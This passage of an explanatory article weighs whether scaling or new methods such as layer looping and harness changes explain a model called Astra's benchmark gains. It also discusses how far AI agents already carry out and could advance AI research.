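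It is much harder to say what removed the other limits, because developers change several things at once. Latent Space calls Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's data-centre programme, and describes it as "lightly looped". "Looped" usually means that a network runs some of its layers more than once. If a 60-layer network repeats 20 of its layers once, it does 80 layers' worth of computation without any extra weights. Looping changes the architecture in order to use more computation, so people who credit scaling and people who credit new methods can both cite it as evidence.

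The harness is the only change whose effect has been measured separately. On ARC-AGI-3, it accounts for Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, but not for the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, since both models used the standard harness for those scores. Only OpenAI could work out how much of that earlier rise came from the bigger computers, the looping or the training. The record is evidence against the claim that language models could never do these things, but it doesn't show that enlarging the 2020 recipe would have been enough.

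Sarma and colleagues propose watching what happens when training runs cost $10 billion or more. If models at that scale handle unfamiliar problems, causal questions and long chains of reasoning robustly, that would strengthen the case for scaling. If they remain brittle, that would strengthen the case for new architectures. Either result would show whether the industry's overall approach is working, but to find out whether scale alone made the difference, a developer would also have to train smaller models with the same recipe and give them the same tests.

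### Could AI find the missing methods?

Even if AGI needs a new method, AI systems may be able to invent it. Sarma and colleagues describe sceptics who think current systems lack the creativity to devise the architectures that would replace them. Genewein and colleagues raise the related possibility of an "abstraction barrier", in which a model trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data.

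AI already does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The newsletter Latent Space found that Astra could choose and train models, label data, and start and stop experiments while managing 20 to 50 other agents. The newsletter compares this with a junior engineer's work, at about $100 for two days.

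Running experiments well is different from coming up with the ideas behind them. When Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique, the agents fell far short of the human result. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months could therefore come mostly from competent engineering, with very few new ideas. However, the recent proofs show that AI can produce original work in mathematics, where a program can check the result.

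Some AI research has the same advantage. An agent can propose a change to a network, train a small version overnight and see whether the loss falls. Continual learning is harder to study this way, because the aim is for a system to retain what it learns and improve over weeks or months of use. Each serious test takes that long, even with a thousand agents running in parallel.
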